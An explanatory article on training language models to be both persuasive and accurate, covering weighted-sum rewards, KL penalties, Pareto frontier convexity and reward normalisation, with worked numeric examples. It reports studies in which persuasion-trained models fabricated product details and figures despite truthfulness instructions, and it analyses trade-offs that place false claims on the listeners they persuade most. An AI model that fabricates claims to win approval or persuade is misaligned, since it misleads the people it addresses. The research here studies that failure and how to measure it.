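# Training language models for persuasion and factual accuracy together: weighted rewards, accuracy floors, reranking and weight-conditioned policies

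## Persuasion and accuracy as two training targets

A language model writes a reply one piece of text at a time, giving each possible next piece a probability. After the initial training on large amounts of text, developers can adjust these probabilities so that replies that score high on a chosen measure become more likely. If the measure is how far a reply moves the reader's opinion, the model becomes more persuasive. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, models trained this way often also became less accurate, inventing figures, product details or evidence.

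Several methods are meant to make a model both persuasive and accurate, either by training it on two scores or by using two scores to choose among its replies. They mostly produce a trade-off between persuasion and accuracy, and some methods cannot produce every possible trade-off.

### Basic terms

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system produces outputs, receives a score for each and shifts towards those that scored well. The score for giving reply y in conversation x is called the reward, r(x, y). The model is called the policy, π(y | x), because it assigns a probability to each possible reply y in conversation x. Training can need many thousands of scored replies, more than people can read in the time available, so developers often use replies that people have already scored to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the scores of new replies.

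In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) train Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to persuade a second model to accept proposals on topics such as medical treatment or personal finance. The second model plays the listener and stays fixed during training. Qwen3-4B produces four conversations for each scenario, and training makes the messages in the better conversations more probable and those in the worse ones less probable. After training, the simulated listener fully accepted the proposal in 52.5% of 120 test scenarios, compared with 25.8% when the best off-the-shelf model tested did the persuading.

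Liu and colleagues also use a KL penalty, a cost for moving the policy's reply probabilities away from those of the starting model. (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another.) With π₀ for the starting model, training then maximises

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀), where KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y | x) · ln[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)],

and the sum runs over all possible replies. The number β sets the price of moving away.

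An invented example makes this concrete. Suppose a model has three possible replies to one listener, each containing five checkable claims:

| Reply | Persuasion score (points) | Accuracy score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 60% (3 of 5 claims) |
| B | 6 | 80% (4 of 5 claims) |
| C | 4 | 100% (5 of 5 claims) |

A starting policy that picks each of the three replies equally often averages 6.7 points of persuasion and 80% accuracy. If training on persuasion alone moves it to 80% A, 10% B and 10% C, persuasion rises to 9.0 points and accuracy falls to 66%. The KL divergence of this shift is 0.46. At β = 1, the penalty subtracts 0.46 from a gain of 2.3 points, so the shift still improves the training objective. At β = 10, it subtracts 4.6, which is more than the gain, so the shift makes the objective worse. The penalty would be the same for an equally large shift towards C. It protects accuracy only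 to the extent that the starting model was accurate, and it also limits gains in persuasion.

None of the three replies beats another on both scores. A fourth reply with 5 points and 70% accuracy would be a poor choice because B scores higher on both. The Pareto frontier is the set of achievable score pairs where neither score can rise without the other falling. If the model must pick a single reply, A, B and C all lie on the frontier and the fourth reply does not.

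### How persuasion is scored

The most direct way to measure persuasion is an experiment on people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked participants in Britain to rate their agreement with a policy stance from 0 to 100, before and after a text conversation. A control group chatted with a model about a neutral, non-political topic. The persuasion score is the difference between the two groups' average agreement afterwards, adjusted for each person's initial rating. The control group matters because people's ratings can change for reasons unrelated to the argument.

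On this scale, AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters, who had researched the issues and could win cash prizes. In a separate experiment with real money, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations for Save the Children.

A score taken right after the conversation is weak evidence of how long the effect lasts. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again five to ten months later, the AI effect among those who responded had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. An average of before-and-after differences also hides how opinions change during the conversation. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked participants for a new rating after every message from the persuading model. About half barely moved, while the others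 shifted substantially early on and then drifted part of the way back. A policy rewarded only at the end gets no information about which message changed opinions or about the people it failed to persuade.

Experiments on people are also slow and costly, so training usually relies on a substitute, such as a reward model's prediction. This costs little per reply, but it is most reliable for replies that resemble the reward model's training examples, and training pushes the policy towards unusual ones. The policy can then raise the predicted score without persuading anyone. Predictions may be unreliable even before that happens. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) cites an earlier finding by Durmus and colleagues that persuasiveness scores from models did not correlate well with human judgements.

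The other common substitute is a simulated listener, a language model instructed to play the person being persuaded. In the courtroom experiments in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026), a simulated juror states a probability of conviction, and the reward is the change in that probability. Liu and colleagues instead ask the listener model yes/no questions, such as whether it is more open to the proposal than before, and read off the probability it assigns to each answer.

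Researchers disagree about how well such listeners stand in for people. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) used posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users publish an opinion and mark the replies that changed it. The study paired 3,016 successful replies with unsuccessful ones from the same discussions and asked eight models, each playing the original poster, whether a given reply would change their view. The models' agreement with the real posters, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0.079 to 0.178, where 0 is agreement no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. People responded more to new content and assertive language, while the models preferred replies that stayed close to the original post. The models also agreed with one another considerably more than with people, so replacing one simulated listener with another may not remove the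 error.

Cheng and You reached a more favourable result when 45 people reviewed 149 transcripts and judged that the simulated listener's beliefs changed in reasonable directions and by reasonable amounts. This is a weaker test, because a change can look plausible to a reviewer without being the one a real listener would have made. Moore and colleagues found that a listener with an explicit network of connected beliefs scored 81, close to the 80 for real participants, while a plainly prompted model scored 65. A language model gave those scores, so they are weaker evidence than a direct comparison with people's ratings.

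### How accuracy is scored

To score accuracy, a model usually extracts the checkable claims from a reply or a whole conversation, and a fact-checker, often another model with web search, then rates each one. Hackenburg and colleagues ran this procedure on the persuaders' messages. The accuracy score is the fraction of checkable claims rated accurate. When a task supplies a fixed source, such as a product description or court evidence, the checker can compare each claim with that source instead of searching the web.

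The resulting share counts every claim equally. Reply B scores 80% whether its one false claim is a wrong date or the fact on which the whole argument rests. A reply with no checkable claims has no score until the developer assigns one, and a high score would reward vagueness.

The score also doesn't measure what a reply leaves out. Cheng and You study persuasion by selective disclosure, in which the speaker knows more than the listener and chooses what to reveal. They start from Bayesian persuasion, a branch of game theory in which the listener draws rational conclusions from whatever the speaker discloses. Partial disclosure often serves the speaker better than telling everything or nothing, and it needs no false statement. Reply C could earn its 100% this way, by making five true claims and omitting the strongest objection. The score doesn't capture some forms of pressure either, so Wei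 and colleagues record misrepresentation and coercion separately from fabrication.

### What happens when only persuasion counts

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested how training a model to win an audience's approval affects its honesty. In three simulated markets, the model writes a sales pitch from an Amazon product description, a campaign speech from a candidate's biography, or a social media post from a news article. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini simulates an audience of 20 people, using a short character sketch for each. Each simulated person writes down some thoughts about two versions of a text and then chooses one.

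The experiments used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and two training methods. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model to imitate only the text that most of the audience chose, along with the reasoning the model produced before it. Text feedback does the same and also trains the model to predict the audience's written thoughts, in the hope that it will learn which parts of a text worked.

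El and Zou used GPT-4o to check the texts for dishonesty before and after training. For sales, this meant pitches that would probably count as unfair or deceptive under United States consumer law. For elections and social media, it meant numbers absent from the source text. The table gives the results for text feedback. The gain is the trained model's win rate against the untrained model, in percentage points above 50%.

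| Market | Model | Gain in win rate | Texts with misrepresentation or disinformation, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | +0.5 | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | +5.9 | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | +3.0 | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | +4.9 | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | +7.5 | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | +2.4 | 7.8% → 5.5% |

The best-known figure from the paper, a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, is the Qwen result in the fifth row. Other pairs of figures in the abstract combine runs with different models or training methods, so they do not match the rows here. The trained models made up details, such as a silicone watch case when the product description did not mention silicone, and a death toll of 80 when the news article had at least 78. When two further checks are included, for populist language and encouragement of unsafe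 acts, harmful content rose in nine of the ten combinations of model and check. The exception was Llama on social media, where disinformation fell while engagement grew.

All of this happened even though the prompts told the models to stay truthful. The sales prompt asked for a pitch that stayed true to the description, and the other two asked for faithfulness to the biography and to the facts. These instructions may have reduced the damage somewhat, but there was no run without them to compare against. They did not prevent it because training rewarded whatever the audience preferred, whether or not the text followed the instructions.

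The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The rise in the first row is from roughly 9 flagged pitches out of 1,024 to 13. The disinformation check is also limited, because it flags any new number, even a true one, and misses false sentences that contain no new number. When El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people defined by age, sex, education, income and place of residence, misrepresentation in sales and populist language in elections still rose, but disinformation in elections did not change on average.

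The audiences were simulated, except in one check with human participants. They preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), close to the result in simulation, so the gain in sales appeal carried over to people. The check doesn't show whether people would also have rewarded the deception. El and Zou suggest that real users might draw on outside knowledge and punish fabrications.

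Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments give little support to that hope. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was barely correlated (0.05) with the listener's impression that the other side had lied or made things up. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of checkable claims strongly predicted persuasion, as the team's 2025 study of political persuasion had also found, while the number of accurate claims was a weaker predictor. If listeners do not penalise false claims, a reward based only on their reactions will not do so either, so training or the selection of replies has to include a separate accuracy score.

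The simplest way to combine persuasion and accuracy is to train on a weighted sum of their scores, persuasion plus k times accuracy, with k fixed. With an accuracy floor, training maximises persuasion subject to a minimum accuracy, often using a Lagrange multiplier, a weight on accuracy that rises when the policy misses the floor and falls when the policy exceeds it. Non-linear combinations, such as the product of the two scores, make the value of extra persuasion depend on how accurate the reply is. Best-of-n reranking samples n replies from an unchanged model and sends the one that a scoring rule ranks highest. A weight-conditioned policy takes the desired weights as an input, so one model can offer a range of trade-offs.

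## What a non-convex frontier is and where one comes from

Some training methods can reach a given trade-off only if the Pareto frontier has the right shape. Suppose replies A, B and C now have the following scores, each based on 20 checkable claims:

| Reply | Persuasion score (points) | Accuracy score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 60% (12 of 20 claims) |
| B | 6 | 95% (19 of 20 claims) |
| C | 8 | 80% (16 of 20 claims) |

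As in the earlier example, all three replies lie on the frontier if the model must send everyone the same one. With persuasion on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis, the straight line from B to A falls 35 percentage points over 6 points of persuasion. At C's 8 points of persuasion, the line is at 95 − 2 × 35/6 = 83.3% accuracy. C's accuracy is 80%, so C lies below the line.

A set of points is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points. The set {A, B, C} is not convex. Its frontier is non-convex where it lies below a line segment joining two other achievable points, as it does at C.

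Because of this position, C never has the highest weighted sum. With accuracy in percentage points, C beats A only when the weight k on accuracy is above 0.2 and beats B only when k is below 0.133, so no value of k makes C beat both. *A Closer Look at Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives* (Das and Dennis, 1997) is the standard reference for this weakness of weighted sums. *A Framework for Controllable Pareto Front Learning with Completed Scalarization Functions* (Tuan, Hoang and colleagues, 2023) cites it for the statement that weighted sums cannot find solutions on the non-convex part of a frontier.

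A developer may still have good reason to want C. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2013) describes a mine owner who can send equipment to a site with one mineral, a site with another, or a site that has both but less overall. The owner may prefer the site with both because it partly satisfies clients with different interests, even though it maximizes no weighted sum of the two yields.

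### Why random choice makes the set of averages convex

A language model normally samples its replies, so it can send A to some listeners and B to others. If it picks A with probability 3/7 (about 43%) and B with probability 4/7 (about 57%), the averages are

persuasion: 3/7 × 12 + 4/7 × 6 = 8.57 points

accuracy: 3/7 × 60% + 4/7 × 95% = 80%.

This matches C on accuracy and exceeds it on persuasion. With 40% A and 60% B, the averages are 8.4 points and 81%, which is better than C on both. If random choice is allowed, mixing A and B can achieve any average on the line between them, so C is no longer on the frontier.

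The same holds for any number of replies and any scores. Let s(x, y) be the pair of scores that reply y earns in conversation x, and let μ(x) be the share of conversations of type x. The average scores of a policy π are

V(π) = Σ μ(x) · π(y | x) · s(x, y),

where the sum runs over all conversations and replies. Take any two policies, π₁ and π₂, and a number λ between 0 and 1. Define a third policy by averaging their probabilities:

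π₃(y | x) = λ · π₁(y | x) + (1 − λ) · π₂(y | x).

These probabilities are nonnegative and add up to 1 in each conversation, so π₃ is a valid policy. V is linear in these probabilities, so V(π₃) = λ · V(π₁) + (1 − λ) · V(π₂). As λ goes from 0 to 1, V(π₃) covers the line segment between V(π₁) and V(π₂). The set of achievable averages is therefore convex.

The proof assumes that the developer can use any combination of reply probabilities and that the final score is an average of the scores for individual replies. A frontier can be non-convex only if at least one of these assumptions fails.

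In conversations with several messages, it matters whether the model randomises once per conversation or separately for each message. Suppose the model sends two messages, each in the style of A or of B. Two A messages earn 12 points at 60% accuracy, two B messages earn 6 points at 95%, and a conversation that switches style sounds inconsistent and earns only 2 points at 77.5%. Flipping a fair coin for each message makes half the conversations inconsistent and averages 5.5 points, while flipping once for the whole conversation averages 9 points. Average accuracy is 77.5% either way.

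The second kind of policy, called a mixture policy, picks one of several policies at random to follow for each conversation. Roijers and colleagues prove that, for any policy, some mixture of policies that are each optimal for some weighted sum of the objectives does at least as well on every objective. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2022) likewise describes a finite set of policies optimal for weighted sums as a basis for constructing the whole frontier.

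A single language model can imitate a mixture without storing the result of the coin toss, because it reads the transcript before each message. Let P₁(h) be the probability that policy 1 would have written the model's side of the transcript h so far, and P₂(h) the same for policy 2. The model then follows policy 1 for its next message with probability

λ · P₁(h) / [λ · P₁(h) + (1 − λ) · P₂(h)],

and policy 2 otherwise. If the first message is clearly in the style of A, this probability is close to 1 and the model continues in that style. The same reasoning applies to each piece of text within one reply.

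Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, prove the general version. They show that the set of achievable averages is convex for stationary policies, whose choice probabilities depend only on the current state. Researchers had believed for more than a decade that this set was irregular, which was the main reason to think that weighted sums miss part of the frontier. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, and a language model with a fixed vocabulary and a limit on conversation length meets that condition.

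### Whether the mixture is acceptable

The mixture of A and B has better averages than C, but it spreads false claims unevenly across listeners. Under C, every listener gets 4 false claims out of 20. Under the mixture, 43% of listeners get 8 and 57% get 1, which also averages 4.

If a developer cares only about the total number of false claims, the two policies are equally accurate and the mixture persuades more. This view is easier to defend when each false claim does about the same harm wherever it appears than when harm grows faster than the number of errors, for instance if a listener with one wrong fact can still make a sound decision but a listener with eight cannot. B's accuracy also doesn't help the people who get A, and they have no way of knowing that others got a more accurate reply.

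Roijers and colleagues raise a similar concern about medicine, where choosing a patient's treatment by coin flip may be inappropriate. The comparison is imperfect because clinical trials do assign treatments at random, with the patients' consent and when doctors do not know which treatment is better. Here the developer already knows that A is less accurate.

A rule that every reply must be at least 75% accurate excludes A, leaving only B, C and mixtures of the two. C is the most persuasive of these. The shape of the frontier therefore depends partly on how inaccurate a reply the developer is willing to give any one listener.

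### Averaging before or after scoring

The disagreement about the mixture can be framed as whether to average the scores before or after combining them. Let f be a rule that turns a pair s of persuasion and accuracy scores into one number. A developer can average s over all replies and then apply f, which gives f(average of s), or apply f to each reply's scores and then average the results, which gives the average of f(s). *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019) calls the first scalarised expected return and the second expected scalarised return.

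The table compares C with the mixture of 3/7 A and 4/7 B under three rules. The order does not affect C because everyone gets the same reply.

| Rule f | C | Mixture, averaging first | Mixture, scoring first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion + 0.1 × accuracy in percentage points | 16.0 | 16.6 | 16.6 |
| Persuasion × accuracy | 6.40 | 6.86 | 6.34 |
| Persuasion if accuracy is at least 75%, otherwise 0 | 8.0 | 8.6 | 3.4 |

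The weighted sum gives the same result whether the developer averages first or scores first, and *gTLO* (Dornheim, 2022) shows that this holds for weighted sums in general. Under the other two rules, the mixture beats C if the developer averages first and loses to C if the developer scores first.

If the developer averages the scores first, no rule that rewards higher scores can make C the best policy, because the mixture of 40% A and 60% B is better on both averages. If the developer instead applies f to each reply before averaging, each reply gets a single number, and the best policy sends the reply with the highest number. That reply is C whenever f ranks C above A and B, as the 75% rule does. A non-linear rule can therefore select a reply on the non-convex part of the frontier, but only if the developer applies it to individual replies.

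Within a conversation, it again matters whether rewards are added up before or after they are scored. Roijers and colleagues give the example of a rule that penalises the larger shortfall from a target of 3 units on each of two objectives. One step earns (0, 3) and the next earns (3, 0). Together they earn (3, 3), which meets the target and scores 0. Scored separately, each step misses the target on one objective and gets −1.515, for a total of −3.03. Similarly, a friendly opening message followed by a careful factual one could score well as a conversation even if each message scores poorly by itself.

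A non-linear rule is difficult for standard reinforcement learning methods that value a sequence by adding the rewards of its steps, because the best next message can depend on the scores so far. Peng, Tian and Fain extend the standard equations in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences* so that the policy takes account of the time and the accumulated reward. A developer who scores each conversation once, at the end, doesn't need to add rewards across steps, but the model still has to learn which messages produced the score.

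### Deterministic policies

A deterministic policy always gives the same reply to the same input. Language models are deterministic, or nearly so, when set to choose the most probable next token at every step. A deterministic policy violates the proof's assumption about reply probabilities because it can give a reply only probability 0 or 1.

Even then, a dent like C can disappear. Roijers and colleagues adapt an example in which three actions earn (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). If the policy must repeat one action forever, none of the three beats another on both objectives. But a deterministic policy that alternates between the first two averages 1.5 on each objective, more than the 1 from repeating the third. When later rewards count for less, alternating still beats repeating the third action as long as each step counts for more than half as much as the one before.

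A persuading model can do something similar across listeners. Suppose there are seven equally common types of listener, who all react to the replies in the same way. A deterministic policy that sends A to three types and B to the other four has exactly the same averages as the mixture, 8.57 points and 80%. With thousands of different opening messages, deterministic policies can come very close to any point on the line. A dent remains when there are few distinct inputs, or when the developer requires similar listeners to get similar replies.

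Training can also produce near-deterministic policies unintentionally. With a weighted sum of persuasion and accuracy, A is the best reply for every k below 6/35 (about 0.171) and B is the best for every k above it. At exactly 6/35, A, B and all mixtures of them tie, so the 43% mixture scores no higher than any other. Lu, Herman and Yu give this as a reason why weighted sums perform poorly in practice even though the achievable set is convex. Almost all weights lead to a corner of the frontier, and a tiny error in the weight can move the policy from one corner to another.

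To fix this, they add a reward for randomness to the training objective. This rounds off the corners, much as a fixed KL penalty smooths the curve that training traces as the weight changes. On four simulated robot tasks, their method gave higher average returns than the earlier weighted-sum methods they tested. Performance fell again when the reward for randomness was too large, because the policy became more random at the expense of the actual objectives.

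### Limited model capacity and incomplete training

The convexity proof assumes that the model can assign any combination of probabilities to its replies, which a model with few adjustable parameters may not be able to do. Suppose a model has one adjustable number t and gives replies A, B and C probabilities proportional to eᵗ, e⁻ᵗ and 1. A large positive t makes A almost certain, and a large negative t makes B almost certain. Between these extremes, the model always gives C some probability.

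To send A and B in the ratio 3 to 4, this model has to send 28.7% A, 38.2% B and 33.1% C. Its average accuracy is 80%, the same as the mixture's, but its persuasion is 8.38 points instead of 8.57. Every intermediate value of t falls short of the line, so the model's frontier bends inwards. This happens only if the developer uses a single model. Keeping two copies, one with high t and one with low t, and choosing between them at random for each conversation restores the line.

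This limit should matter less for large language models, which have billions of parameters and can learn to produce two very different replies to the same prompt, but how much less has to be measured. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, found that Ministral-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost accuracy when training shortened their answers. They suggest that the models had already reached their limits during pretraining or lacked the capacity to learn some objectives. Either explanation would account for a conflict between brevity and accuracy, but that conflict could also exist on a convex frontier.

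Training may also stop before it reaches the frontier. It adjusts the model in small steps, so it can settle at a Pareto-stationary point, where no small change in the parameters improves every score, although a large change would. *Enabling Pareto-Stationarity Exploration in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Hairi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) treats the objectives as non-convex and aims for Pareto-stationary points, which is a weaker goal than finding the true frontier.

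Progress can also stall because the model rarely samples the better replies. Suppose a starting policy produces C 98% of the time and A and B 1% each. If training compares four sampled replies per prompt, as Liu and colleagues did with conversations, all four will be C in 92% of cases (0.98⁴). They earn the same reward, so comparing them provides no training signal. A run that stalls here ends near C, while runs from other starting points may end at A or B.

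If the developer plots the three final models, C appears as a dent in the frontier. The dent is there because of where training stopped, and choosing at random between the models that ended at A and B would still give better average scores than C.

### When the accuracy metric bends the frontier

The proof also requires the final score to be an average over replies or conversations. But accuracy is often reported as the share of all claims, pooled across conversations, that are accurate. This gives more weight to conversations with more claims.

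Suppose one policy makes 25 claims per conversation with 62% accuracy, and another makes 5 claims with 90% accuracy. If a mixture policy uses each half the time, every two conversations contain an average of 30 claims, of which 15.5 + 4.5 = 20 are accurate. The pooled accuracy is 66.7%, lower than the 76% average of the two policies' accuracy rates, because five in every six claims come from the less accurate policy.

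In general, if the first policy handles a share λ of conversations, pooled accuracy is

[15.5λ + 4.5(1 − λ)] / [25λ + 5(1 − λ)].

Average persuasion changes linearly with λ, but pooled accuracy does not. Suppose the policy with 25 claims scores 12 points for persuasion and the other scores 6. An equal mixture scores 9. To reach 76% pooled accuracy, the developer could use the more persuasive policy in only one conversation in six, which would lower average persuasion to 7 points. A third policy with 9 points and 70% pooled accuracy would lie below the straight line between the first two, yet no mixture of them would beat it. The frontier would therefore be non-convex there, even with unlimited randomisation and perfect training.

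The frontier bends inwards here because the less accurate policy makes more claims. If instead the policy with 90% accuracy made 25 claims and the one with 62% accuracy made 5, an equal mixture would have a pooled accuracy of 85.3%, above the 76% average. An inward bend is more likely for persuasion. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, more checkable claims were associated with more persuasion, so training for persuasion may well both increase the number of claims and lower accuracy.

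A developer can avoid the bend by recording the average number of accurate claims and the average total number of claims separately. Each is an average over conversations, so the convexity proof applies to persuasion and the two counts together. The proof also applies to the share of conversations that are at least 75% accurate, because that share is the average of a score of 1 or 0 for each conversation. It does not apply to the accuracy of the worst conversation or the median, since neither is an average.

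### Does language-model training make the frontier non-convex?

Lu, Wang and colleagues argue that randomly generated text creates a highly non-convex relationship between a language model's parameters and its scores, so fixed reward weights cannot find the best trade-offs. This argument treats two different kinds of convexity as the same.

A neural network's scores are almost certainly a non-convex function of its parameters, but we can infer little from this about the set of scores the network can achieve. Suppose a model has one parameter, t, and sends A with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) and B otherwise. As t increases, its persuasion score follows an S-shaped curve, which is neither convex nor concave. But its pairs of persuasion and accuracy scores all lie on the straight line between B's scores and A's.

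The argument rests on a theorem, which Tuan and colleagues restate, that weighted sums can find every Pareto-optimal solution when the set of solutions is convex and every objective, written as a cost, is a convex function. Neural networks do not meet this condition. But the condition is sufficient, not necessary, so the achievable scores can still form a convex set when it isn't met.

Lu, Wang and colleagues cite the survey by Roijers and colleagues to support the point that weighted sums fail on the non-convex parts of a frontier. In the same survey, Roijers and colleagues prove that the frontier has no such parts when policies may randomise. The randomness of generated text is therefore a reason to doubt that the frontier is non-convex.

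Their experiments do not establish the shape either. They train models to solve mathematics problems accurately, briefly and clearly, and report that changing the weights during training gives better results than fixed weights, in some cases on all three objectives at once. If a fixed-weight run had found the policy with the highest weighted sum, no other policy could beat it on every objective, because that policy would have a higher weighted sum too. Those cases therefore suggest that the fixed-weight runs stopped short of the frontier. This is a good practical reason to try other training methods, but it does not show what shape the frontier has.

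A narrower version of the claim is reasonable. If a developer must deploy one model with a limited range of behaviour, its frontier can have a dent, and training may fail to find policies that a larger search would find. *Learning Pareto Set for Multi-Objective Continuous Robot Control* (Shu, Shang and colleagues, 2024) relies on the convexity result of Lu, Herman and Yu to justify weighted sums for neural networks that control robots. That justification requires the networks to be able to represent all the relevant policies, at least approximately, which the original proof does not show.

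El and Zou's experiments do not show the shape of the frontier between persuasion and accuracy. Each run compares a model before and after training, which gives two points, and a straight line fits any two points. Hackenburg and colleagues compared groups of human and AI persuaders, whose scores do not show what one model could achieve with different training.

A direct test would involve training several models for different trade-offs, averaging accuracy by conversation, and comparing each intermediate model with a random mixture of its neighbours. It would also need many participants. In the example, C and the equally accurate mixture differ by 0.57 points of persuasion. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, detecting that difference with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level would take about 19,000 people in each group. Simulated listeners would avoid the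 need to recruit so many people, but errors in the simulation could easily be larger than the difference being measured.

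## Weighted-sum rewards

A weighted sum combines the two scores into one reward, persuasion + k × accuracy, and the developer chooses k before training. If accuracy is the fraction of claims that are accurate, raising it from 0 to 1 adds as much reward as k points of persuasion. At k = 10, raising accuracy by 10 percentage points adds as much reward as 1 point of persuasion.

Replies A, B and C, with 12, 6 and 8 points of persuasion and 60%, 95% and 80% accuracy, earn these rewards:

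| Reply | k = 10 | k = 17.14 | k = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18.0 | 22.3 | 27.0 |
| B | 15.5 | 22.3 | 29.8 |
| C | 16.0 | 21.7 | 28.0 |

The best reply switches from A to B at k = 6/0.35 = 17.14. This is the earlier threshold of 0.171 multiplied by 100, because accuracy is now on a scale from 0 to 1. C is never the best reply, and it comes closest at the threshold, where it is 0.57 points behind both A and B.

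### Score scales and normalisation

The right value of k depends on the units of both scores. If a developer measures persuasion from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 100, the threshold falls from 17.14 to 0.1714, and k = 10 selects B instead of A. *Two is better than one* (2026) reports a similar problem from combining a score for agreement among a model's answers, which lies between 0 and 1, with a score for the model's confidence, whose scale depends on the size of the model's vocabulary. The confidence score influenced the updates about ten times as strongly as the agreement score, only because of its scale.

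Many training methods also rescale rewards automatically. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the method that Wei and colleagues use, samples several replies to the same prompt and gives each one an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

Training then raises the probability of replies with positive advantages and lowers the probability of the others.

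If the developer adds persuasion and k × accuracy before this division, k keeps its meaning, because the division affects both parts equally. *CorrGRPO* (2026) makes this point and adds that the size of the update still changes. In a group of one A, one B and one C, for example, the division makes a gap of half a point count about as much as a gap of several points. At k = 17.14, their rewards differ by at most 0.57 points and have a standard deviation of 0.33, so C gets an advantage of −1.15. With persuasion as the only reward, A leads B by 6 points and gets an advantage of 1.09.

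This is a particular risk when responses that score higher on persuasion tend to score lower on accuracy. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) warns that such opposing scores can cancel out in the sum, which pushes its standard deviation towards zero and turns noise into large updates.

*GDPO* (2026) proposes normalising each score separately within the group and adding them afterwards. The advantage then depends on persuasion in standard deviations plus m times accuracy in standard deviations, where m is the weight that the developer sets. Multiplying through by the standard deviation of persuasion shows that this is a weighted sum with

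effective k = m × (standard deviation of persuasion) / (standard deviation of accuracy).

In the group of A, B and C, the standard deviations are 3.06 points and 0.176, so m = 1 gives an effective k of 17.4, and B has the highest reward by a small margin.

The same m gives a different k in another group. Suppose half the listeners are receptive, and A, B and C score 12, 6 and 8 points with them. The other half are resistant, and each reply scores a third as much. The threshold k between A and B is 17.14 for receptive listeners and 5.71 for resistant ones. With a fixed k of 10, the best policy sends A to receptive listeners and B to resistant ones, which averages 7 points at 77.5% accuracy. With separate normalisation, the effective k for resistant listeners is also a third as large, so both groups get A or both get B. An equal mixture of those two policies has the same accuracy but averages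 6 points.

The fixed k does better because it allows inaccuracy where that increases persuasion the most. The model therefore makes its false claims to the people they persuade most, which some developers would rather avoid.

Normalising over a whole batch of conversations gives every listener the same effective k, but that k can drift during training. Suppose the standard deviation of persuasion stays at 3 points while that of accuracy falls from 0.15 to 0.05 because the replies become more uniformly accurate. With m = 0.5, the effective k rises from 10 to 30. When it passes 17.14, the best reply changes from A to B, although the developer has changed nothing. Dividing each score by a constant measured once before training prevents this drift.

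*BalCapRL* (2026) gives a different reason for normalising the scores separately. When training adds the scores before normalising them, all replies with the same weighted sum get the same update, which discards information about how they differ. But a developer who fixes k is treating those replies as equally good, so the lost information matters only if the weighted sum was the wrong objective.

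### The optimum under a KL penalty

Training usually also includes a KL penalty for moving away from the starting policy. For a single conversation, with r(y) for the weighted sum that reply y earns, the objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) · r(y) − β · Σ π(y) · ln[π(y) / π₀(y)].

The best policy has a simple formula. Because r(y) equals β · ln e^(r(y)/β), both sums fit into one:

J(π) = −β · Σ π(y) · ln[π(y) / (π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β))].

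The terms π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β) do not add up to 1, so call their total Z and divide by it:

π*(y) = π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z.

Substituting π* gives

J(π) = β · ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term does not depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are the same, so π* is the unique optimum. Under π*, each reply's probability is its starting probability times exp(reward/β), rescaled so the probabilities add up to 1.

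The odds of one reply over another change by a factor of e^(reward difference/β), so a reward lead of 0.69β doubles them. Every reply that the starting policy can produce keeps a nonzero probability, so C remains possible at every k, even though no k makes it the best reply.

### Why a sweep of weights can draw a dent

To see the whole trade-off, a developer might train several models with different weights and the same β, then plot their scores. The curve can bend inwards even though the set of achievable average scores is convex.

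To see this, rescale both scores so that the lowest of the three replies gets 0 and the highest gets 1. A becomes (1, 0), B becomes (0, 1) and C becomes (0.333, 0.571), with persuasion first. Let the reward be w × persuasion + (1 − w) × accuracy, so that w = 0.5 corresponds to k = 17.14. With equal starting probabilities and β = 0.5, the formula gives:

| w | Share of A, B, C | Average persuasion | Average accuracy | KL divergence |
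|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.5%, 9.7%, 18.8% | 0.778 | 0.204 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 34.4%, 34.4%, 31.3% | 0.448 | 0.522 | 0.001 |
| 0 | 8.7%, 64.1%, 27.2% | 0.177 | 0.797 | 0.25 |

The middle policy has a persuasion score of 0.448 and an accuracy of 0.522. It lies below the straight line between the first and last policies, which has an accuracy of 0.530 at the same persuasion score.

The middle policy scores as it does because training barely changed it. The starting policy has almost the same averages, 0.444 and 0.524. At w = 0.5 the three replies earn 0.5, 0.5 and 0.452, and these differences are too small to outweigh the penalty for a large change. At w = 1 or w = 0 the best reply earns a full point more than the worst, so training changes the policy much more.

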